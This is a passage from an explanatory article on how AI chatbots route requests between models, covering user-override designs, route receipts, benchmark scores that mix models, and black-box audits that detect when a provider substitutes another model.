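The simulation paused from time to time so that the pilots could answer questions, such as which tasks had been automated in the last round. On questions that tested comprehension, they scored 0.85 out of 1 when they decided on the changes in automation and 0.70 when the system did. With an extra panel showing the workload estimate and the system's thresholds, the scores were 0.82 and 0.57. Explaining the forced changes therefore didn't make up for the loss of control.

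Some of this advantage may be trivial, because people who have just pressed a button to hand over a task are likely to remember doing it. On simpler questions about what was on the screen, the aviators did slightly worse when they were in charge. They also spent less time watching the automated tasks, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as a sign of well-founded trust. But the automation was only about 80% reliable on most tasks, so some of the reduced monitoring could have been complacency.

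Other results favour automatic switching. Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022), in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle*, put 24 people in a driving simulator with two steering settings, a sensitive one suited to curves and another suited to straight roads. In one condition, the car changed the setting at fixed places. In another, an arrow advised drivers when to press a button to change it. On curves, drivers kept their lane better and reported less effort when the car changed the setting. One driver with the button drove the whole curved section in the wrong setting.

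Yet 10 of the 24 participants ranked the automatic system third or fourth out of four, behind at least one system with no switching. When asked directly, 13 preferred to do the switching themselves and 11 preferred to leave it to the car. The experiment also favored automation because the car had the exact locations of the curves, whereas a model router has to estimate how hard a request is.

The timing of automatic help matters too. In *Adaptive automation*, an experiment on distracted driving, people reported the lowest workload when automated steering took over as they became distracted. In another arrangement, the automation steered until the distraction began and then returned control, which increased the demands on drivers just as they became distracted. Some quota fallbacks resemble the second arrangement because heavy users lose access to the strong model in the middle of their hardest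 work.

A poorly chosen trigger can also make automatic help unpleasant. In another experiment, 36 people ran a simulated industrial process in quiet and under noise. Neither adaptable automation, which people set themselves, nor adaptive automation, which reacted to their performance, clearly improved performance. People with adaptable automation managed the process more actively and felt more confident, while those with adaptive automation reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. Melman and colleagues mention that a performance-based trigger may be too insensitive to activate the automation often enough, which is one possible reason for results like this.

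*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* tested Calhoun's preference on a factory task. Twenty-seven people assembled gearboxes with a robot that either ran at a fixed speed, slowed down as they came near, or had buttons for changing its speed. The self-adjusting robot was the fastest, but it ran at full speed whenever nobody was close, while the robot with buttons started at 65%. Compared with the fixed-speed group, people with the buttons felt more autonomy and found the work more demanding, and people with the self-adjusting robot felt more absorbed in it. Only six people worked with the self-adjusting robot, so this is weak evidence for either side.

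Automatic switching seems most useful when the system has enough information to tell what is needed and the person has no time to decide. Some US Air Force fighter aircraft take over from the pilot when they detect an imminent collision with the ground, and the National Academies credit the system with saving several lives. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lease has time to decide, and the router has less information about the lease than the aircraft has about the ground. A programmer supervising several coding agents at once is closer to the pilot's situation, with less attention to spare for each decision.

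### When to switch, stay or ask

A product can switch models automatically when the user's wishes are fairly clear and ask when they aren't. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 Microsoft Research paper, gives a rule for deciding which to do.

Horvitz developed the rule for LookOut, a program that read incoming email and helped people schedule meetings. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the chance that the user wanted to open the calendar. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking. Each action has one value if the user wants the help and another if not. The rule weights these values by the probability of each case and picks the action with the highest average.

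Suppose a chatbot can switch to a slower, stronger model, and p is the chance that the user wants the switch. The values below are invented, and 1 is the best outcome.

| Action | User wants the switch | User doesn't want it | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.6p |
| Stay | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.6p |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 + 0.1p |

Asking takes time, so it is not the best outcome in either column, but it is never a bad one. If p is 0.5, switching is worth 0.70, staying 0.60 and asking 0.80, so the chatbot should ask.

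Staying and asking are equally good when 0.9 − 0.6p = 0.75 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.15 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.21. Asking and switching are equally good when 0.75 + 0.1p = 0.4 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.35 ÷ 0.5 = 0.70. The chatbot should therefore stay with the fast model when p is below 0.21, ask when p is between 0.21 and 0.70, and switch when p is above 0.70. For the email translation, p might be 0.1, so the chatbot stays. For the two lease clauses, p might be 0.8, so it switches without asking.

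These thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that unwanted help is worse when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. Repeated questions also become more annoying. If this lowers both values of asking by 0.1, the range in which the chatbot should ask shrinks to between 0.36 and 0.50.

An easy undo also shrinks the range. If the user can stop the slow model with one click and get the fast answer immediately, an unwanted switch does less harm, so its value rises above 0.4.

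| Value of an unwanted switch | Stay | Ask | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (no easy undo) | below 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.70 | above 0.70 |
| 0.6 | below 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.50 | above 0.50 |
| 0.7 | below 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.25 | above 0.25 |
| 0.8 | below 0.125 | never | above 0.125 |

If the value of an unwanted switch is above about 0.71, the chatbot should never ask users before switching. This is a good argument for automatic switching with an undo button, because it spares users most of these questions.

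But the argument works only if people notice the switch. If the undo raises the value of an unwanted switch from 0.4 to 0.7 for those who notice it, and only half do, the average value is 0.55, and the chatbot should keep asking until p reaches 0.57 instead of 0.25. If the switch is completely hidden, the undo button changes nothing. An undo is also much less useful when the switch is to a weaker model, since the user may act on a wrong answer before seeing any reason to reverse the switch.

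The thresholds depend on whose values go into the rule. Horvitz meant the value to the user, and LookOut let people set the values or the two thresholds themselves. A company could also count its own costs. If it subtracts 0.1 each time the strong model runs, the thresholds rise to 0.25 and 0.75, and some users who would have got the strong model automatically have to ask for it or answer a question first.

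Estimating p is also harder for switching models than for scheduling meetings. LookOut learned from what people did after reading an email, and most people know whether they want to schedule a meeting. Many ChatGPT users had never tried a reasoning model, so they could hardly know whether they wanted one. A system that estimated p from their past choices would have put it near zero and never offered them the stronger model.

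### The launch of GPT-5 and the return of choice

OpenAI's router gave those users reasoning without requiring them to choose it. When GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, GPT-4o, o3 and other models that people had been using disappeared from the menu, and by default the router decided how much reasoning each request got.

GPT-5's automatic switcher was broken for much of launch day, which made the model seem less capable than it was. Paying users could work around the fault by selecting GPT-5 Thinking manually, up to a weekly limit, but free users could not. Complaints soon filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some users had built workflows around a particular model or believed the router was sending their questions to cheaper ones, while others missed GPT-4o's manner. One user wrote in a post with 10,000 upvotes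 that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, suggested to Goldman another explanation for the poor answers, but couldn't confirm it. The router may sometimes have sent parts of one question to different models, so that the combined answer contradicted itself. If so, choosing a single model would have fixed the problem.

On Sunday, Altman said that GPT-4o would return and that paying users would get more reasoning messages. He admitted that "suddenly deprecating old models" people relied on for work had been a mistake. Within days, ChatGPT had three settings for GPT-5: Auto, Fast and Thinking. The Decoder reported that GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users and that OpenAI had promised notice before removing it again. Another setting restored o3 and other older models, and users could see which model had produced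 an answer by hovering over the Regenerate button.

The new choice had limits. After 3,000 Thinking messages in a week, ChatGPT automatically moved the user to a smaller model. GPT-4.5, the most expensive older model, remained available only on the Pro plan because, Altman said, it "costs a lot of GPUs" (the chips that run the models).

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the backlash can't be attributed to automatic switching alone. It removed familiar models, cut reasoning quotas, introduced a model with a cooler manner and launched a router that broke. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset mainly because GPT-5 wasn't noticeably better than GPT-4. Users might have been far less angry if the router had worked and they could still choose models from the old menu.

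The best evidence for the router is the rise in reasoning use that Altman reported after the launch. His figures don't separate the router's choices from the users' own, and higher quotas may explain part of the rise among subscribers. But the sevenfold increase among free users within days is hard to explain without the router. It suggests that many people miss out on available help when they have only a menu. It is less clear that they wanted that help, since slower answers reportedly reduced daily use.

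OpenAI later made the choice more manual. It withdrew the router for free and Go users in December 2025, then gave paying subscribers a slider. Automatic changes now happen mainly as fallbacks when users reach their usage limits. Free users therefore have more control than in August 2025, but if they use that control as rarely as they did before GPT-5, most of them get less reasoning.

Platformer argued that companies should give users control where possible and otherwise be transparent, and should give several months' warning before withdrawing a model. It accepted that some people use reasoning models for questions that don't need them. It suggested showing the model's name, so that someone who sees the ordinary model handle a complex question well might choose it next time. People would then learn to use the menu by seeing which model answered, which they can't do if the router is hidden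 or the menu has no labels.

### Four kinds of override

An override can apply before a switch, during it or after the answer has arrived. The subscriber with the lease could use any of these overrides.

| Override | What the subscriber does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Chooses GPT-5.5 Thinking for the whole conversation | The model may become unavailable |
| Limit on routes | Allows automatic choice but excludes the mini model | No permitted model may be free |
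| Retry | Sends the question again to a stronger model | The subscriber has to suspect the first answer |
| Refusal | Declines the mini model and waits | Work stops |

A *fixed model* makes the product easiest to learn, because the same model answers every time. But it loses the savings from routing, and users have to judge which questions need the stronger model. Even a fixed choice ends when the company withdraws the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1. If users choose "Latest", the model behind that name can still change. If they choose a specific model, the effort level can still vary unless they can set that too.

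A *limit on routes* keeps most of the savings from routing. A law firm might let a router choose freely among models that had passed the firm's own test on contracts, and a hospital might exclude models from companies with which it has no data agreement. Microsoft's router lets developers favour quality or low cost, and employers can restrict the models that Copilot's Auto may use. Such limits suit organisations that have someone to test the models. They also need a rule for when no permitted model is available, because a product that quietly ignores the limit in that case removes the override when it is needed.

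A *retry on a stronger model* costs nothing until someone uses it, and users don't need to know anything about the models beforehand. But it can fix only the errors that users notice. Participants in a study by Palod and colleagues caught fewer than half of the wrong answers, so a retry button could have fixed fewer than half of them, even if every retry had succeeded. Retrying works better for code that crashes than for a plausible but wrong reading of a lease, because the crash is easier to notice.

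A system that lets users refuse can either wait for their consent or go ahead unless they object. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants who identified targets with automated agents performed better under both arrangements than when they did everything manually. Users can therefore keep a right to refuse without necessarily losing the benefit of automation.

If a coding tool needs consent to switch models during an overnight task, the programmer wakes up to an unfinished job. If it can switch unless the programmer objects, the weaker model will have done the work. Switching may be better for a report, where a mediocre result can be more useful than an unfinished one, but waiting is better when the weaker model would badly alter a database. LookOut handled a smaller version of this problem by withdrawing its question when the user didn't reply, which was safe because doing nothing left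 the calendar unchanged.

After a safety flag, the user can refuse the weaker model but can't insist on the stronger one. Claude, for example, has a setting that pauses the conversation instead of switching models.

### Who uses an override

There seem to be no published figures on who uses these controls in AI products or how often. Indirect evidence suggests that few people do. Few of ChatGPT's free users used reasoning models when they had to select them by hand, and most Claude Code users stayed on the lower default effort. In the robot experiment, workers who could change the robot's speed did so about once on average, though they may have found a speed that suited them. Low use can mean that the default is good, that people don't know about the control, or that they can't tell when they need it.

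When few people use an override, the protection it provides depends on who they are. For example, say 10 of 100 users do high-stakes work and would each lose 50 units from unsuitable switches, while the other 90 would each lose 1, for a total loss of 590. If seven of the high-stakes users lock their model to prevent switches, they avoid a loss of 350, or 59% of the total. If seven users chosen at random do so, they avoid 7% on average.

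Professional programmers may well resemble the first group, since they use the tools daily and have a strong reason to learn the settings. The subscriber with the lease probably doesn't, because someone who signs a lease once every few years has little reason to have explored the menu, even though a lot is at stake.

An override can also help people who never use it, because other people's use of it gives the provider evidence of routing faults. Suppose users normally retry 1% of answers on a stronger model, and a fault in the router raises this to 1.5%. In 100,000 answers, retries would rise from about 1,000 to 1,500, whereas chance alone would usually shift the number by only about 30. The provider could detect the fault within hours, even though no single user could have recognised it. OpenAI lost some of this evidence in August 2025, when it introduced a new router and also cut down the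 model menu, leaving free users with no manual choice.

Like the retry button, the signal misses wrong answers that people believe, because they don't retry them. It also helps only if the provider looks for it and wants to fix the problems it reveals. For rare, serious tasks such as the lease, a careful default would probably protect more people than another menu control. ChatGPT could ask before using the mini model to read a long contract, but not before using it for the recipe.

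## Records and outside tests of which model answered

If ChatGPT asks the user before the mini model reads a contract, that protects the user at the time, but it doesn't help an employer who discovers six weeks later that a summary left out an important clause. The notice is gone by then, and the employee may not remember it. A label in the chat history would give little more than the model's name. Researchers have a related problem, because when they publish a score under a model's name, readers assume that the product with that name will perform the same way.

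### Route receipts

Schmalbach proposes that the provider attach a route receipt to every answer. The receipt records the model, effort, tools and fallbacks, and can also record which model the user requested, any safety action and whether the answer was complete. It also records what didn't happen, such as a fallback, so that an investigator doesn't have to look for it.

The receipt leaves out the model's private reasoning, the router's scoring formula and the thresholds of safety checks. The provider must mark any hidden field as redacted and give a reason. How much of the receipt is visible depends on who is reading it.

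| Reader | What they see |
|---|---|
| User | Short labels, such as "model changed", "search used" or "safety restriction applied" |
| Developer | The model or class of model that answered, types of tool, and broad reasons for a fallback or safety action |
| Administrator | Fallback rates across the organisation, processing regions, and signs that someone is probing the safeguards |
| Auditor | The fullest record, including the reasons for redactions and the fields hidden from others |

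This only partly meets Anthropic's concern that visible safeguards help attackers, who could still probe with nothing more than the label "safety restriction applied".

The proposed format also has a gap, because it makes the requested model, the actual model, the effort level and the tools optional. Its ten required fields include the time, the fallback status and whether the model's name is a moving alias. A provider could therefore issue a valid receipt that records the name as a moving alias without identifying the version behind it.

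### A contract summary that went wrong

Schmalbach illustrates the idea with Northstar, a fictional company whose software summarises contracts for lawyers. Northstar tests its product on a model called contract-pro-latest, lets the model search the uploaded contracts, and allows fallbacks to keep the service available. Two months after launch, a memo describes an indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses) as unconditional, although the contract contains an exception.

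Without a receipt, the engineers have many possible causes to consider. The search may have missed the clause, or a fallback model may have had too little room for the whole document. The receipt shows that the model completed its run at high effort, with no fallback, no downgrade to slower capacity and no truncated input. It also lists the six passages that the search returned. The name "latest" pointed to a version dated April 18, 2026, but Northstar had tested the March 2 version.

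The engineers can now check whether the exception was in one of those passages, then rerun the request on the March version with the same passages. In the story, the newer version condenses exceptions more heavily. Northstar could stay on one version or add a test for exceptions of this kind.

One rerun wouldn't be conclusive. If the April version drops the exception in 30% of attempts, it would still get a single rerun right 70% of the time, but it would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time. The engineers also need the March version to still be available.

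### The survey of April 2026

Schmalbach reviewed the documentation of eight platforms and serving systems as of April 29, 2026. None offered a single portable record of the whole route for each answer, although most offered parts of one.

| Platform | What the documentation described | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's programming interface | Class of capacity used, web searches, citations | Version behind an alias, general record of fallbacks |
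| Anthropic's programming interface | Class of capacity used, web searches, citations | Version behind the name, full fallback path |
| Amazon Bedrock | Class of capacity used, model its router chose | Record of searches, region for each request |
| Google Vertex AI and Gemini | Settings for routing and thinking | Record of the route actually used |
| Microsoft Foundry | Router modes, notices about model versions | Record of the route for each answer |
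| OpenRouter | Name of the fallback model | Record of searches, unified receipt |
| vLLM and SGLang, for running models on one's own machines | Logs or metrics for the operator | Portable record for each answer |

Anthropic has since filled part of the gap in its records for developers who turn on automatic safety fallbacks. According to its *Refusals and fallback*, the response names the model that answered, marks the point where another model took over, gives the category of the safety flag and lists every attempt. For about an hour afterwards, the software may send requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. Those replies have no handover marker, so the developer has to notice that the list of attempts includes the fallback model but not the requested one.

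Schmalbach measured no live system, so the survey can't show how often aliases change or fallbacks occur. A more serious limit is that the provider writes the receipt. When OpenAI accidentally shortened Extended thinking in January 2026, an accurate receipt in Schmalbach's format would have listed the requested effort as Extended and the run as complete, so the user would not have learned of the change. If the receipt had also included the number of reasoning tokens, a customer could have seen the drop by comparing the receipt with older ones. But a dishonest provider could falsify that number, so receipts need some kind of outside check.

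### Scores that mix two models

Independent evaluators had trouble determining what they were measuring when Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Claude Code recorded switches to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, which evaluators had to search to find out which model had done each task. Anthropic's API returned a refusal for a flagged prompt unless the evaluator had set up a fallback.

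The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5. With answers from Opus 4.8 included, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second. With every refusal counted as a failure, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied about 38 of the 93 correct answers per 100 questions. The two scores on Vals AI's overall index were almost identical, at 75.14% and 74.92%, so a biologist choosing a model by that index would not have seen how often Opus 4.8 had answered the science questions.

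The higher GPQA score is a better guide for someone whose software falls back automatically, while the lower one is better for a developer who hasn't set up a fallback. Neither measures how well Fable 5 itself would have answered the flagged questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% for those in which Opus took over. But these were different tasks, so the gap doesn't show how much the switch itself lowered the pass rate.

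A score can also go out of date when the provider changes a classifier but not the model. After Fable 5 returned in July following an export ban, it scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test run by Mercor, roughly 10 points below its June result. Mercor attributed the drop to a new cybersecurity classifier that sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3% on its own. If the rerouted tasks were typical, about half of all tasks must have gone to Opus to cause that drop. The share could be smaller if the classifier tended to flag tasks on which Fable 5 had the greatest advantage.

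A cleaner comparison came in September. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), cites Anthropic's own results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) but different safeguards. By paddo's account, the cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on the command-line test Terminal-Bench by 5.1 points, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. An evaluation of a routed product is much more useful if it gives the date, the share of tasks another model handled, and the scores with and without those tasks.

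### Comparing two sets of answers

Outsiders can test a service without the provider's help. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a method that newer audits still use as a baseline. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. The main simulations used 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 answers from each source.

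The test takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which their text matches. It then calculates a distance:

D = W(copy) + W(service) − 2B

Each W is the average number of matches between two answers from the same source, and B is the average between answers from different sources. If the service runs the same model as the copy, all three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. If answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average and answers from different sources match in 9, D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To test whether chance could explain a D of 6, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two piles many times and recalculate D each time.

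In simulations, the test had a median *power* of 77.4%, meaning that it caught a typical alteration, such as a compressed version of the model, about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 *endpoints* (the addresses at which companies serve a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The results for those endpoints are now dated, but each audit cost less than $1, so a customer could afford to check.

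A difference between a service's answers and those from the published weights doesn't prove that the company served another model, because compression or faulty settings can also change the answers. Some of the endpoints gave answers further from those of Meta's weights than an entirely different model's would have been. For a closed model such as GPT or Claude, the auditor has no published weights to compare against, but can still compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. This may reveal a change, but not whether the earlier answers came from the advertised model.

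### Switches that affect one request in ten

A provider could try to beat a test of which model answered by recognising the test questions and answering them with the right model, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) made audits harder to recognise by using ordinary questions and calling the service only once for each. A provider could also mix a few answers from a substitute model in with the genuine ones, which is harder to counter because most of the answers still come from the right model.

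In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test to detect when a provider occasionally substitutes another model. Occasional substitution leaves a few odd answers in an otherwise normal batch, whereas an honest change to a setting, such as the randomness of the model's word choice, shifts all the answers together. The test uses the claimed model to score how surprising each answer is and adjusts for any shift in the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above the expected level.

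Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 answers from real services and mixed answers from different models themselves. The table shows how often the test detected a service that was advertised as running Qwen3.8-27B but used another model for a tenth of its answers.

| Substitute | Short answers, 200 requests | Short answers, 400 requests | Longer answers, 200 requests | Longer answers, 400 requests |
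|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| The same previous release, from its developer | 42% | 71% | 0% | 0% |

No more than 6.9% of audits raised a false alarm on any of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. Adapted versions of two earlier tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, had no power to detect the main substitutes from the short answers.

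The rows for Qwen3.6-27B matter most for routing, because a router often chooses between closely related models. In those rows, the test ranged from fairly good to useless, depending on who served the older model. Rarer switches are even harder to detect. For short Qwen answers, the test flags a switch only if more than seven of 200 answers look odd, and a provider that switched 1% of requests would add only about two. The test also requires the claimed model's weights, so it can't be used for GPT or Claude.

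Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, avoid the need for weights by asking the service for random digits or strings. Models are poor at being random, and each has its own habits. Their audit can also estimate the share of requests that a known substitute answers:

share = (f − a) ÷ (q − a)

Here f, a and q are the fractions of odd-looking answers from the service, the genuine model and the substitute, respectively. If these are 23%, 5% and 65%, the substitute's share of the service's answers is (23 − 5) ÷ (65 − 5), or 30%. For pairs of models whose answering patterns differed enough, when the substitute gave 30% of the answers, the audit detected it 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. The audit estimated the share to within four percentage points when the auditors had sampled the substitute beforehand.

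However, a request for a random digit is about as easy as requests get. A router that sorts requests by difficulty might send all of these to the same model, so the audit wouldn't show which model answers questions about leases. The audit also doesn't test for changes in effort, on the grounds that a provider billing by the token gains nothing from them. That reasoning fails for subscriptions, where a company saves money on every token the model doesn't use for thinking.

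Switches aimed at particular users can escape these tests. An auditor with a new account could get GPT-5.6 Pro every time while a subscriber with a flagged account doesn't. So the subscriber would have to run the test, probably through a chat window with no control over the model's settings. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a method meant to work within such limits, using only the reasoning summaries that a product displays.

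### Resellers and research papers

The most worrying audit findings concern services that sell access to other companies' models. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten such commercial services in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They held 25-turn conversations in which the model had to remember a user's preference and later update it, and they compared the bills with advertised prices. They reported undisclosed model substitutions, lost context and inaccurate charges.

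In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers that get around price and regional barriers and whose services appear in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of these resellers. Eleven of the endpoints failed a fingerprint check, which compares patterns in the answers with those of known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. Some of the 187 papers may therefore attribute results to a model that did not produce them.

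A pass covers only the period of the test, since a reseller can change models the next day. These findings also provide little evidence about OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The audit of unofficial resellers used the official services as its trusted baseline, so it couldn't have detected a substitution by the model's own developer.

### Legal duties

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the most relevant legal text that Schmalbach cites, requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for *deployers*, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the same systems effectively. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its use, so an employer who ranks job applicants with a routed model is much more likely to fall under these articles than a tenant who asks ChatGPT about a lease. The Act's duties phase in over several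 years.

Neither article mentions model switching. A deployer could reasonably argue that it can't interpret a ranking without knowing which of two models produced it, especially if their error rates differ. Schmalbach accepts that a route receipt wouldn't satisfy the law by itself.

Consumer law may matter more to the tenant, because EU and US rules both prohibit businesses from misleading customers about what they are buying. A reseller that charges for GPT-5 and supplies a cheaper model seems to clearly break these rules. The case is less clear for a subscription whose provider has published its fallback rules, even if few customers have read them. Both cases are hard to prove, because a fingerprint match shows only which model probably answered and can't establish that the seller meant to deceive. A receipt would help, even though the provider writes it, because a customer could hold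 the provider to its statement about a particular answer.
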